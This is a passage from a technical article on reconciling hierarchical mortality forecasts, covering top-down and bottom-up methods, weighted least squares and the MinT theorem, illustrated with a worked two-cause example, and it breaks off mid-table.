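In the example, the total stays at 757 whatever the shares are, but the forecasts for the causes depend heavily on them. OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes several ways to choose the shares. One is to average each series' past shares of the total. Another is to make separate forecasts for the bottom-level series and use only their proportions. A forecaster could also use today's shares.

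| Method | Cause A | Cause B | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rates | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Base forecasts, which do not add up | 274 | 611 | 757 |
| Bottom-up | 274 | 611 | 885 |
| Top-down, average shares of the past 20 years | 452 | 305 | 757 |
| Top-down, today's shares | 379 | 379 | 757 |
| Top-down, forecast shares | 235 | 523 | 757 |

The figures for 20 years ahead are rounded, so some rows differ from their totals by 1. Using average past shares preserves the trends worst. Cause A accounted for 60% of deaths on average over the past 20 years, so it gets 60% of the future total, although its share has already dropped to 50%. Mortality from B has risen every year, but this method forecasts a 39% fall. Using today's shares still gives a 24% fall for B.

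Forecast shares are better here because they let the mix of causes keep changing. This method multiplies each cause's base forecast by 757 ÷ 885, a cut of 14%, so A falls by 3.8% a year instead of 3%, and B rises by 0.2% a year instead of 1%. The cut is the same percentage for both causes, even if a forecaster has good reason to trust one forecast more than the other. OTexts reports that forecast shares tend to work better than other top-down methods, and the textbook's accompanying software uses them by default.

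When top-down forecasting splits the total by past shares, it needs only one forecasting model and avoids the noise of small series. It can work well for series with low counts. But a total carries little information about its parts. A fall in total mortality might come from better treatment of heart disease or from fewer overdoses, and fixed shares would spread it over every cause.

When groupings cross, dividing a total by forecast shares can also give results that depend on the order of division. Suppose the base forecasts are 1,000 deaths in total, 600 from cause A and 400 from B, and 500 each for men and women. The separate forecasts for cause A are 350 deaths among men and 300 among women, and the forecast for B among men is 200. Dividing the total first by cause and then by sex gives 323 deaths of men from A, while dividing first by sex and then by cause gives 318. Shang and Hyndman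 therefore considered bottom-up forecasting suitable for their crossed Japanese data but ruled out top-down and middle-out methods.

### Starting from the middle

Middle-out forecasting makes forecasts at an intermediate level, then adds them up to get the higher levels and splits them to get the lower ones. In the tree of US deaths, a forecaster could make one forecast for heart disease and stroke together, one for injuries and suicide together, and one for everything else. The sum of the three is the forecast for total deaths. If the forecast for heart disease and stroke were 900,000 deaths, splitting it by their 2024 shares would give about 723,000 from heart disease and 177,000 from stroke.

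This is a reasonable compromise for causes of death. Broad groups have less noise than detailed causes and are less affected when a revision of the ICD moves deaths between neighbouring codes. Well-chosen groups also separate diseases with very different trends. The 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study used a similar approach for some rare causes, modelling a broader cause and dividing its deaths in proportion to the available data.

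Neither bottom-up nor top-down forecasting has been consistently better in studies from other fields. Hyndman and colleagues list studies of company earnings, telephone demand and economic growth in which bottom-up forecasts were more accurate. In one of the studies, Dangerfield and Morris (1992) built artificial hierarchies with two bottom-level series each, the same structure as causes A and B. Bottom-up forecasts were more accurate, especially when the two series were highly correlated. Schwarzkopf and colleagues (1988) concluded that bottom-up was better except when bottom-level data were missing or unreliable. Oliveira and Ramos (2019), in *Assessing the Performance of Hierarchical Forecasting Methods on the Retail Sector*, describe the evidence as mixed.

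The exception for unreliable data matters for mortality, because rich countries count total deaths almost completely but identify the underlying causes less reliably.

### The unbiasedness condition

A theoretical objection to top-down forecasting concerns bias. A forecast is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions. Suppose all the base forecasts are unbiased, and write β for the expected future values of the bottom-level series. The expected values of the base forecasts are then Sβ, and those of the coherent forecasts are SGSβ. These are equal for every possible β only if

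S G S = S

The columns of S are linearly independent, so this is equivalent to G S = I, where I is the identity matrix. A method with a fixed G meets the condition if it leaves unchanged any forecasts that already add up. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021) explains that the condition requires SG to be a projection onto the coherent subspace.

Bottom-up forecasting meets the condition, since it would turn (885, 274, 611) into exactly the same numbers. For top-down forecasting of two causes,

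G S = [p₁ p₁; p₂ p₂]

For this to be the identity matrix, p₁ would have to be 1 and 0 at the same time. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased, although a set of shares could be right for one particular year. No fixed shares are right for every possible future. If both causes keep to their trends and the forecaster correctly predicts a total of 885, dividing it equally gives about 443 each, which is 61% too high for A and 28% too low for B.

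Forecast shares change with the base forecasts, so there is no fixed G. They leave coherent forecasts unchanged, but they can still introduce bias because they involve division. Suppose causes A and B each have a true rate of 500, and the forecasts of B and the total are right. The forecast of A is equally likely to be 400 or 600, so it is unbiased. Rescaling the forecasts of A and B to add up to 1,000 changes A's forecast to 444 or 545, which average 495. This bias of 5 is small compared with the original forecast's error of 100.

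The condition assumes unbiased base forecasts, which limits its relevance to mortality. If the forecasts of A, B and the total were all unbiased, the gap between the sum of A and B and the total would average zero. With constant but different cause trends, the sum of the causes is always higher than the extrapolated total, so at least one of the forecasts must be biased. Meeting the condition doesn't remove this bias, and in bottom-up forecasting any bias in the cause forecasts carries over into the total.

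An unbiased forecast can also be less accurate than a biased one. For a rare cause with noisy counts, applying a stable share to the total forecast may be slightly wrong on average but have a much smaller RMSE than an erratic separate forecast. The case against top-down forecasting is stronger for large causes with clear and different trends, because fixed shares produce large errors and the counts are less noisy.

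### Rescaling in the Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study uses a form of top-down adjustment. *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran* describes the study's 2023 round, which covers 292 causes of death, 25 age groups, both sexes and 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023. The researchers model causes separately, so the results don't automatically add up. For typhoid in countries with poor death records, for example, they multiply the estimated number of cases by the proportion that are fatal. This calculation doesn't limit the sum of deaths from typhoid and all other causes.

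*Cause-specific mortality for 249 causes in Brazil and states during 1990–2015* describes how an earlier round of the study estimated deaths. The researchers first estimated deaths from all causes, which they call the mortality envelope, and corrected for deaths missing from official records. They then estimated deaths from each cause, mostly with a tool that combines many statistical models and favours those that best predict data not used to fit them. Finally, an algorithm called CoDCorrect rescaled the estimates for each cause to fit the envelope, following the hierarchy of cause groups. According to *The global burden of typhoid and paratyphoid fevers*, a fundamental principle of the study is that deaths from individual causes sum to all-cause mortality within each age, sex, year and location.

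With estimates of 274 and 611 and an envelope of 757, simple proportional rescaling would give 235 and 523, the same as top-down forecasting with forecast shares. *Estimates of the global, regional, and national morbidity, mortality, and aetiologies*, which covers lower respiratory infections, reports that CoDCorrect's rescaling also takes account of the uncertainty around each cause's death rate.

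CoDCorrect adjusts estimates of deaths that have already happened, not forecasts. In a country with complete registration, the total is close to a known count, while the division by cause depends on the judgement of doctors and coders, so it is reasonable to hold the total fixed and change only the causes. Where many deaths go unregistered, the total is also uncertain and the case for fixing it is weaker. A forecast of total deaths in 20 years' time is more uncertain still. Forcing A and B to add up to 757 closes the whole gap of 128 by changing the cause forecasts, although the extrapolated total may be what is wrong.

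## Reconciling forecasts from every level by weighted least squares

Bottom-up forecasting closes a gap by changing only the total, while rescaling to a fixed total changes only the causes. Newer reconciliation methods start with the base forecasts of every series and adjust all of them, by amounts that depend on how uncertain each one is. In the example of causes A and B, these methods raise the forecast of 757 for the total and lower the forecasts of 274 and 611 for the causes until the causes add up to the total.

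### The closest coherent forecasts

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so the forecaster needs a rule for choosing one. A reasonable rule is to change the base forecasts as little as possible, while changing reliable forecasts less than unreliable ones. To measure the total change, the forecaster squares the change in each forecast, divides it by the variance of that forecast's error, and adds up the results. Changing a forecast by 10 then adds 1 to the total if its error variance is 100, but only 0.0625 if the variance is 1,600.

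In matrix form, which also allows for correlated errors, the problem is to

minimise (ỹ − ŷ)′ W⁻¹ (ỹ − ŷ), subject to C ỹ = 0

Here ŷ holds the base forecasts, ỹ holds the reconciled forecasts, and the prime marks a transpose. C is the constraint matrix, which is [1 −1 −1] for the two causes. W is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

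Girolimetto and colleagues solve a more general version of this problem, which also covers ratios such as death rates, using Lagrange multipliers. For sums, the solution takes three steps. Let λ hold one multiplier for each constraint. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

ỹ = ŷ + W C′ λ

The reconciled forecasts must satisfy C ỹ = 0, so

λ = −(C W C′)⁻¹ C ŷ

Substituting this into the first equation gives the reconciliation formula:

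ỹ = ŷ − W C′ (C W C′)⁻¹ C ŷ

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. C ŷ holds the gaps, one for each sum in the hierarchy, with their signs reversed. Because the true values add up, any gap must come from forecast errors, so C W C′ is the covariance matrix of the gaps. W C′ holds the covariance of each forecast's error with each gap. Multiplying W C′ by the inverse of C W C′ therefore gives the coefficients from regressing the forecast errors on the gaps. The forecaster uses these coefficients to estimate the error in each base forecast from the gaps, then subtracts it.

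### The adjustment in the two-cause example

When the hierarchy has a single total and the forecast errors are uncorrelated, the formula adjusts each forecast by a share of the gap between the total forecast and the sum of the cause forecasts. That share is the forecast's own error variance divided by the sum of all the error variances. If the cause forecasts add up to more than the total forecast, reconciliation raises the total and lowers the causes.

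Suppose the standard errors of the forecasts are 30 for the total, 10 for cause A and 40 for cause B. The variances are then 900, 100 and 1,600, which add up to 2,600. The total absorbs 900/2,600 of the gap of 128, which is 44. Cause A absorbs 5 and cause B absorbs 79. This table compares the result with two simpler choices of W:

| Weights | Diagonal of W | All causes | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
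| Base forecasts | | 757 | 274 | 611 |
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 800 | 231 | 568 |
| Structural | 2, 1, 1 | 821 | 242 | 579 |
| Error variances | 900, 100, 1,600 | 801 | 269 | 532 |

(The causes in the second row differ from their total by 1 because of rounding.)

The forecast for cause B changes most in the last row because it is the least certain, so a large error in it is the most likely explanation for the gap. Changing only B would give a weighted distance of 128²/1,600, or 10.2, and changing only the total, as in bottom-up forecasting, would give 18.2. Sharing the gap in proportion to the variances gives 6.3, the lowest possible distance.

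Equal weights ignore these differences and change each forecast by about 43. This cuts the forecast for cause A, the most reliable of the three, by 16%. Structural weights set the variance of each series in proportion to the number of bottom-level series it contains, which is two for the total here. This would be correct if the bottom-level errors were uncorrelated and equally large, and the error in the total were as variable as their sum.

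Adding causes also affects the two simpler choices differently. With equal weights and 11 causes, reconciliation moves the total by only a twelfth of the gap, and a finer classification keeps the reconciled total even closer to its separate forecast. With structural weights, the total moves by half of the gap however many causes there are, provided they form a single level.

Neither equal nor structural weights suit causes of very different sizes. Suppose cause A were split into two causes, with base forecasts of 264 and 10. Equal weights would lower every cause's forecast by 32, leaving the rare cause with an impossible death rate of −22. Structural weights would give it −11. Rare causes usually have small absolute errors, so weighting by error variances changes their forecasts much less, although it doesn't rule out negative rates.

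Some of the older methods are special cases of the formula. As the variance of the total grows without limit, the result approaches the bottom-up forecasts. If the variance of the total is zero, the total stays fixed and only the causes are adjusted. If the variance of each cause is also proportional to its forecast, the result is the proportional rescaling described for the Global Burden of Disease study. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so proportional rescaling is the right adjustment when the total is known exactly and the errors in the causes are uncorrelated and come only from Poisson variation.

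### Reconciliation as an average of direct and indirect forecasts

The same solution fits the general form ỹ = S G ŷ, with

G = (S′ W⁻¹ S)⁻¹ S′ W⁻¹

From the right, W⁻¹ weights the base forecasts by their precision, and S′ collects the weighted forecasts that bear on each bottom-level series. The inverse then rescales them so that forecasts which already add up stay unchanged. The result is a set of bottom-level forecasts, which S adds up. For the two causes with equal weights,

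G = ⅓ × [1 2 −1; 1 −1 2]

so the reconciled forecast for cause A is (757 + 2 × 274 − 611) ÷ 3, or 231.

The negative weight on cause B looks odd, but it has a simple explanation. There are two ways to forecast cause A: directly, which gives 274, or by subtracting the forecast for B from the forecast for the total, which gives 146. The reconciled forecast is a weighted average of the two. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, proved that this works for any hierarchy. The best weights are those that Bates and Granger derived in 1969 for averaging competing forecasts of the same quantity. When the errors of two forecasts are uncorrelated, each gets a weight inversely proportional to its variance. With the error variances of the example, the averages are:

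| Series | Direct forecast (variance) | Indirect forecast (variance) | Weight on direct forecast | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 757 (900) | 885 (1,700) | 65% | 801 |
| Cause A | 274 (100) | 146 (2,500) | 96% | 269 |
| Cause B | 611 (1,600) | 483 (1,000) | 38% | 532 |

For cause B, the indirect forecast (the total minus A) is more reliable than the direct one, because the forecasts for the total and for A are both fairly accurate, while B's own history is erratic.

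Larger hierarchies offer more indirect forecasts. In the tree of US deaths with three sums, each cause has four candidates. For heart disease, they are:

- its own forecast
- the forecast for heart disease and stroke together, minus the forecast for stroke
- the forecast for all causes, minus the forecasts for the other four bottom-level series
- the forecast for all causes, minus the forecasts for the injuries and suicide group, stroke and everything else.

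Any other unbiased forecast for heart disease that combines the base forecasts linearly is a mixture of these four. Li and colleagues also showed that finding the best weights for one cause at a time gives the same answer as solving for all causes together.

Li and colleagues note that users find it hard to see why reconciliation should change a forecast for one product because of forecasts for unrelated products. A health planner might similarly ask why a forecast of suicides depends on one for heart disease. It does because subtracting the forecasts for heart disease and the other causes from the forecast for all deaths gives an indirect forecast of suicides. For a cause as small as suicide, this indirect forecast would usually be very inaccurate, so good weights would give it almost no influence.

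### From national accounts to forecasting

The least-squares approach began as a way to correct economic statistics. In 1942, Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade published a method for balancing estimates of national income, which came from different sources and did not add up. Their method adjusted the figures using a measure of how precise each one was. Byron treated the task as a constrained optimisation problem in papers of 1978 and 1979. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is similar.

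National accountants never learn the true value of each component, so they rely partly on judgement to decide how precise each estimate is. Forecasters, however, can eventually compare their forecasts with what happened and use the errors to estimate W.

George Athanasopoulos, Roman Ahmed and Rob Hyndman applied equal-weight reconciliation to forecasts of Australian tourism in 2009. Hyndman and colleagues set out the theory in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2011, which OTexts' *10.9 Further reading* recommends reading first. They treated the base forecasts as data in a regression:

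ŷ = S β + ε

Here β holds the unknown expected values of the bottom-level series, and ε holds the errors. Generalised least squares, which allows for errors that are correlated or unequal in size, would give the best estimate of β. But it requires the covariance matrix of ε, which Hyndman and colleagues did not know how to estimate for a large hierarchy. They instead assumed that the errors add up in the same way as the data. Under this assumption, the covariance matrix cancels out and ordinary least squares, with equal weights, is optimal. They called this result "remarkable" because the weights depend only on the structure of the hierarchy and never need updating.

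The assumption that the errors add up exactly is hard to defend when there is a substantial gap between the summed forecasts and the forecast of the total. If the errors add up, so do the base forecasts, and there is nothing to reconcile. Hyndman and colleagues recognised that the assumption was only approximate but expected it to hold roughly for any reasonable base forecasts. In the two-cause example, the cause forecasts sum to 17% more than the forecast of the total, which is not negligible.

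In 2016, Hyndman, Alan Lee and Earo Wang proposed basing the weights on data again, using the variances of the base forecast errors. *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, by Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, introduced structural weights. That paper is about making forecasts for short periods, such as months, consistent with forecasts for longer ones, such as years.

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) returned to the full covariance matrix in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. According to *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026), they showed that the covariance matrix of ε in the earlier regression cannot be identified. In the two-cause example, the regression uses up two of the three numbers in each set of base forecasts to estimate β. Only the gap is left for estimating the covariance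 matrix, and forecasters can't tell from past gaps how much of the variance came from A, B or the total. Wickramasuriya and colleagues instead used W, the covariance matrix of the differences between the base forecasts and the actual values, which forecasters can estimate from past errors.

### The MinT theorem

Their method is called MinT, short for minimum trace. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, so the trace of an error covariance matrix is the summed variance of all the errors. The theorem assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased and that their error covariance matrix W is known and invertible. It considers every reconciliation of the form S G ŷ that keeps the forecasts unbiased, which requires G S = I. Among these, the smallest summed error variance comes from

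G = (S′ W⁻¹ S)⁻¹ S′ W⁻¹

This is the same G as before. So if the distance uses the true W, the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts are also the unbiased ones with the smallest error variance.

The proof starts with the errors of the reconciled forecasts. The actual values y already add up, so S G y = y, and the reconciled errors are

y − S G ŷ = S G (y − ŷ)

Their covariance matrix is therefore S G W G′ S′. Now write G* for the MinT solution. Any other allowed G equals G* + D, where D S = 0, because both matrices have to satisfy the unbiasedness condition. Multiplying out gives

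G W G′ = G* W G*′ + D W D′

The cross terms vanish because G* W D′ = (S′ W⁻¹ S)⁻¹ (D S)′ = 0. Any other choice of G therefore adds S D W D′ S′ to the covariance matrix of the reconciled errors. The diagonal entries of this added matrix are variances, which can't be negative, so no other G gives smaller error variances than G*. This is essentially the Gauss-Markov theorem, the standard result on why least squares is efficient.

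Wickramasuriya and colleagues noted that the summed variance of all series is at least as large as the summed variance of the bottom-level series alone, and minimised the bottom-level sum. Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, point out that this argument still needs a proof that minimising either sum gives the same solution. They give a more direct proof with Lagrange multipliers.

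MinT minimises the error variance of each series as well as the sum of these variances. Ando and Narita show that giving some series more importance than others doesn't change the solution, a result that Panagiotelis and colleagues had published in 2021. A pension system that needs only total deaths and a hospital that needs only cancer deaths should therefore use the same reconciled forecasts, provided that W is correct. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* that in practice accuracy may get worse at some levels even when it improves overall.

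In the example, the error variances of the base forecasts sum to 900 + 100 + 1,600 = 2,600. If those variances are right and the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, MinT halves the sum to 1,300. Equal weights would reduce it to 1,733 and structural weights to 1,825, while bottom-up forecasting would raise it to 3,400. Equal weights would also more than triple the error variance for cause A, from 100 to 322, because they adjust a good forecast too much.

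The gap is large enough to cast doubt on these assumptions. A variance of 2,600 implies a standard error of 51, so a gap of 128 is 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the errors were normal and unbiased, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Either the variances are too small or at least one forecast is biased. Bias is the more likely explanation, because extrapolating constant but different cause trends always produces a gap in the same direction, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

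### Estimating W from past errors

MinT requires a W for the year being forecast, which nobody can observe in advance. The usual estimate comes from in-sample one-step residuals. A forecaster fits each model to all the available years, uses it to predict each year from the years before, and records the errors. The sample covariance matrix of these errors is

Ŵ₁ = Σ (e(t) − ē)(e(t) − ē)′ ÷ (n − 1)

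where e(t) holds the errors of all the series in year t, ē is their average, and n is the number of years with errors.

For mortality, the errors have to be in death rates or counts, because the log rates used in the Lee-Carter model don't sum across causes. This creates a problem when a rate has changed greatly. If errors for cause A are always about 2% of its rate, their variance was 11 times as large 20 years ago, when the rate was 911, as it will be when the rate is 274. Averaging past error variances would make the future forecast look less reliable than it is. One remedy is to estimate the percentage errors and multiply them by the forecast rates.

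In-sample residuals can also make a forecast look too reliable. A model with many parameters can fit past data closely, so its residuals are small even if it forecasts badly. MinT then gives its forecast a large weight and barely changes it. Unusual years also have a strong influence, because the variance calculation squares the errors. One pandemic year with an error ten times the usual size adds as much to a variance as 100 ordinary years.

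### One-year errors and long horizons

Mortality forecasters often look decades ahead, while Ŵ₁ describes errors one year ahead. Wickramasuriya and colleagues assumed that the matrix for h years ahead is a multiple of the matrix for one year ahead:

W(h) = k(h) × W(1)

Under this assumption, the forecaster doesn't need to know k(h), because it cancels out of the reconciliation formula. Multiplying the variances in the example by 20 would still give 801, 269 and 532.

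The assumption is reasonable if every series follows a random walk with drift, because the variances and covariances all grow at the same rate. It fails when some shocks are temporary and others are permanent. Suppose two causes of death both have a forecast error variance of 100 one year ahead. Deaths from the first, such as influenza, fluctuate around a stable average, while deaths from the second follow a random walk. If we ignore errors in estimating the average and the drift, the variance 20 years ahead is still 100 for the first cause but 2,000 for the second. Weights based on one-year errors would adjust both forecasts equally, although the second should be adjusted 20 times as much.

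*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) confirms that there is no standard way to estimate W for forecasts more than one step ahead. It cites 2024 work in which Girolimetto and co-authors used residuals from forecasts several steps ahead. This is difficult with annual deaths because long periods overlap heavily within a short record. A 45-year record contains 25 pairs of years 20 years apart, but only two 20-year periods fit without overlapping.

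None of these estimates can account for a change of trend that has no precedent in the data. Lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose steadily before the 1970s, and forecasts that extrapolated the rise would have had modest errors. Little in those residuals would have led MinT to give the extrapolation less weight.

### Too many series for too few years

Even the one-year matrix is hard to estimate. For p series, W contains p variances and p(p − 1)/2 covariances, or p(p + 1)/2 numbers in all. Dividing deaths by 11 causes, two sexes and ten age groups gives 396 series, counting all the totals. The main estimators differ greatly in how much they require from the data:

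| Method | Estimate of W | Values to estimate for 396 series |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Ones on the diagonal | 0 |
| Structural weights | Number of bottom-level series in each series, on the diagonal | 0 |
| Variance weights | Residual variances on the diagonal | 396 |
| MinT with sample covariance | All residual variances and covariances | 78,606 |
| MinT with shrinkage | The same, with covariances reduced towards zero | 78,606 and the amount of shrinkage |

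A record of 45 annual observations gives at most 44 one-step errors for each series, or 17,424 numbers for all 396. That is less than a quarter of the number of values in W, but the larger problem is that the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. To be invertible, it would need 396 independent patterns of error, and 44 years of errors provide at most 44. For at least 352 independent combinations of series, the estimated variance is therefore exactly zero, as if those combinations were perfectly predictable. The constraint form of the formula doesn't help, because it requires inverting a matrix for 176 sums that also has no inverse.

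With somewhat more years than series, the matrix would be invertible but still unreliable. With 45 observations, two unrelated series typically have a sample correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. The 396 series form 78,210 pairs, so even if all the true correlations were zero, around 3,500 of the estimates would be larger than 0.3 in size by chance. These chance correlations would cause MinT to transfer forecast deaths between unrelated causes and age groups. Inverting the matrix makes this worse, because it gives the largest weights to the combinations with the smallest estimated variances.

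Shrinkage is the standard remedy. It averages the sample covariance matrix with its own diagonal:

Ŵ = δ × Diag(Ŵ₁) + (1 − δ) × Ŵ₁

The variances stay the same, and every covariance is multiplied by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.6, for example, a sample correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.12. Setting δ to 0 gives the full sample matrix, and setting it to 1 gives the variance weights. Wickramasuriya and colleagues calculated δ from the data with a formula by Schäfer and Strimmer, which generally gives a larger δ when the correlations are poorly estimated. The matrix has an inverse as long as δ is above zero and every series has some error.

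*10.8 The optimal reconciliation approach*, a chapter from an online forecasting textbook, recommends shrinkage whenever there are at least as many series as observations. Nugteren and colleagues report that shrinkage estimators have typically performed best in comparisons. For several hundred series by age and cause, the realistic choice is between shrinkage and variance weights. Shrinkage can use strong correlations between errors, which matter when deaths move from one cause to another, but with a short record it may shrink them almost to zero.

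### Recent work on W

In a 2024 review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Athanasopoulos and colleagues cover machine learning and Bayesian methods, as well as applications that include demography. They warn of "volatile performance of MinT, especially for short time series". Steinmeister and Pauly (2024) studied this problem in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, using semiconductor sales data. Their most extreme case had 110 series with 24 observations each, so W contained 6,105 different values.

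To solve this, they divide the hierarchy into small families, each with one series and the parts directly below it. They apply MinT to one family at a time and repeat until the forecasts stop changing, which usually takes several dozen to several hundred rounds. In the tree of US deaths, this would mean reconciling all causes with the three groups below them, then each of the two pairs of causes with its own total. The number of values to estimate would fall from 36 to 22. The reduction is much greater in large hierarchies. With six levels below the top and three parts to every series, the number falls from 597,871 to a few thousand.

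In simulations with series of 15, 30 and 60 observations, this method often reduced the RMSE more than ordinary MinT when the base forecasts came from ARIMA or exponential smoothing models. An exponential smoothing model forecasts from an average that gives recent observations more weight. Ordinary MinT was generally best when the base forecasts came from Gaussian process regression, a more flexible method that was less accurate in most of the simulations. It also performed better than expected on very short series. When the record is long enough, Steinmeister and Pauly advise choosing between methods by testing them on held-out data.

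Li and colleagues shrink the sample covariance matrix towards one in which a single common factor affects every series, by a different amount in each, and the remaining errors are independent. For 396 series, this target has about 800 values to estimate. Shrinking towards a diagonal matrix instead assumes that errors in different series are unrelated unless the data strongly indicate otherwise. The single-factor target could suit mortality, since a severe winter or a pandemic raises deaths from many causes and at many ages in the same year, and shrinking the correlations towards zero would remove some of that real correlation.

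They also propose stabilising the weights on the direct and indirect forecasts. One version pulls the weights on indirect forecasts towards zero, which in the limit gives bottom-up forecasting. Another pulls all the weights towards a simple average, because simple averages have often performed as well as estimated weights in other forecasting research. They choose how strongly to pull the weights by testing on held-out data. Li and colleagues found the framework competitive with existing methods on labour force and electricity generation data, but they did not test it on deaths.

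Other researchers treat W as uncertain or avoid estimating it for long horizons. *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* reports that Møller and colleagues showed in 2024 that shrinkage is equivalent to starting with a prior belief about the weights and updating it with data. Nugteren and colleagues fit the forecasting models with a penalty for gaps between the forecasts for totals and the sums of their parts. This removes the need for a separate error covariance matrix at each horizon, but the penalty only reduces the gaps, so the forecasts may still not add up exactly.

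## When reconciliation must reduce forecast error and when it need not

Two mathematical results support the claim that reconciled forecasts are more accurate than base forecasts. The first holds for every outcome, but only for the error summed across all the series. The second applies to each series separately, but only on average, and it assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased and the error covariance matrix is known.

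### A guarantee from geometry

Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved the first result in *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*. The outcome lies on the plane of coherent values, and equal-weight reconciliation moves the base forecasts to the nearest point on that plane, which means moving them at right angles to it. The base forecasts ŷ, the reconciled forecasts ỹ and the outcome y therefore form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at ỹ. By Pythagoras' theorem,

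‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − ỹ‖² + ‖ỹ − y‖²

where ‖ ‖² stands for a sum of squares. The left side is the summed squared error of the base forecasts, and the last term is that of the reconciled forecasts. The middle term is the summed squared adjustment, which is positive whenever there is a gap. So the reconciled forecasts always have the smaller summed squared error.

The argument also works for other choices of W, if the distance divides by W as in the reconciliation formula. Two directions are at right angles in that distance when their product through W⁻¹ is zero. From the formula for ỹ,

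(ỹ − y)′ W⁻¹ (ŷ − ỹ) = (ỹ − y)′ C′ (C W C′)⁻¹ C ŷ = 0

because ỹ and y both add up, which makes C(ỹ − y) zero.

The size of the improvement doesn't depend on the outcome, so a forecaster can calculate it 20 years before learning any of the death rates. With equal weights and two causes, it is always a third of the squared gap, or 5,461 in the example of causes A and B.

The proof applies only when the constraints are sums. With ratios such as death rates, the coherent values lie on a curved surface, and the guarantees in *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) then cover only some forecasts.

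### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose both causes follow their trends, so the outcome is 885 for all causes, 274 for A and 611 for B. The base forecasts for the two causes were perfect, and only the total was wrong, by 128. Equal-weight reconciliation changes the forecasts to 800, 231 and 568. The summed squared error falls by a third, from 16,384 to 10,923, as the theorem requires. But the forecasts for A and B are each wrong by 43, so they are worse for a health planner who needs only those two.

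By other measures, the whole set gets worse. The sum of absolute errors rises from 128 to 171, and the mean absolute percentage error from 4.8% to 10.7%. Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones, so spreading an error over three series lowers the sum of squares even when it raises the sum of absolute errors. The summed squared error of the log rates also rises, by about 80%, so the theorem does not guarantee lower error in a study that reconciles rates and scores their logarithms.

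With unequal weights, even the summed squared error of the rates can rise. In each row of this table, one base forecast is wrong by 128 and the other two are right. The last column uses the earlier example's error variances of 900 for the total, 100 for A and 1,600 for B.

| Outcome (all causes, A, B) | Wrong forecast | Summed squared error, base | Equal weights | Variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
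| 885, 274, 611 | All causes | 16,384 | 10,923 | 13,233 |
| 757, 146, 611 | A | 16,384 | 10,923 | 23,316 |
| 757, 274, 483 | B | 16,384 | 10,923 | 4,411 |

Variance weights do very well if the wrong forecast is B, the least certain one, and badly if it is A. The error falls by the same amount in every row when measured in the distance that uses these variances. But that distance treats missing A by 10 as equal to missing B by 40, which probably matches few people's actual losses, if any.

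In *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, Wickramasuriya shows how to bound the increase in error that reconciliation can cause. The bound depends on the largest factor by which the matrix SG can lengthen an error vector. Equal weights are the only weights for which SG never lengthens one. In the example, variance weights can raise the summed squared error by at most 50%, while bottom-up forecasting can triple it.

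The theorem also requires the actual values to add up across the hierarchy. Nugteren and colleagues broke this condition in a simulation by adding separate measurement noise to every series. The stricter version of their method, which penalises forecasts that don't add up but doesn't force them to, had a root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE, the RMSE relative to that of a naive forecast) of 0.68, against 0.69 or 0.70 for MinT. On data that added up exactly, all the methods scored 0.70. Final death counts do add up, so the noisy case matters little for them.

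### Better on average

If the base forecasts are unbiased and W is known, MinT does not increase the expected squared error of any series. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* explains that this guarantee holds only on average. Wickramasuriya and colleagues had earlier argued that MinT forecasts are at least as good as base forecasts, but they measured error by the distance weighted by W. Under ordinary squared error, MinT forecasts can be less accurate than the base forecasts in any particular year.

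Suppose exactly one forecast is wrong each time, with probabilities proportional to the error variances: 35% for the total, 4% for A and 62% for B. The average of the last column in the table above is then 8,192, half the error of the base forecasts. The bad result for A occurs only 4% of the time.

Some mistakes about W don't change the reconciled forecasts. Suppose an unusually severe winter raises deaths from A, and hence total deaths, by 30 more than forecast. Both forecasts miss by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. Shocks of this kind add a matrix S Ω S′ to W, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the shocks at the bottom level. The reconciliation formula uses W only in the product W C′, and S′C′ is zero, so the extra term drops out. Wickramasuriya used this to prove that MinT and the original regression method of Hyndman and colleagues have the same solution, although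 they use different covariance matrices. Equal weights can therefore be right even when some series are much harder to forecast than others, as long as the part of the errors that doesn't add up is about equally large in each series.

Reconciliation detects errors only through gaps between the forecast of total deaths and the sum of the cause-specific forecasts. It cannot correct errors from a pandemic or a new treatment that changes the causes and the total consistently, because those errors don't affect the gaps.

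### Biased forecasts

Base forecasts are seldom unbiased in practice, as Spiliotis, Petropoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019) point out in *Improving the forecasting performance of temporal hierarchies*. Mortality forecasts are inherently biased, as shown by the persistent gap between the sum of the cause-specific forecasts and the forecast of total mortality.

Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose the forecast for the total is too low by 128 on average, the forecasts for A and B are unbiased, and the variances are as before. MinT passes part of the bias on to the causes:

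| Series | RMSE of base forecast | RMSE after MinT |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 131 | 87 |
| Cause A | 10 | 11 |
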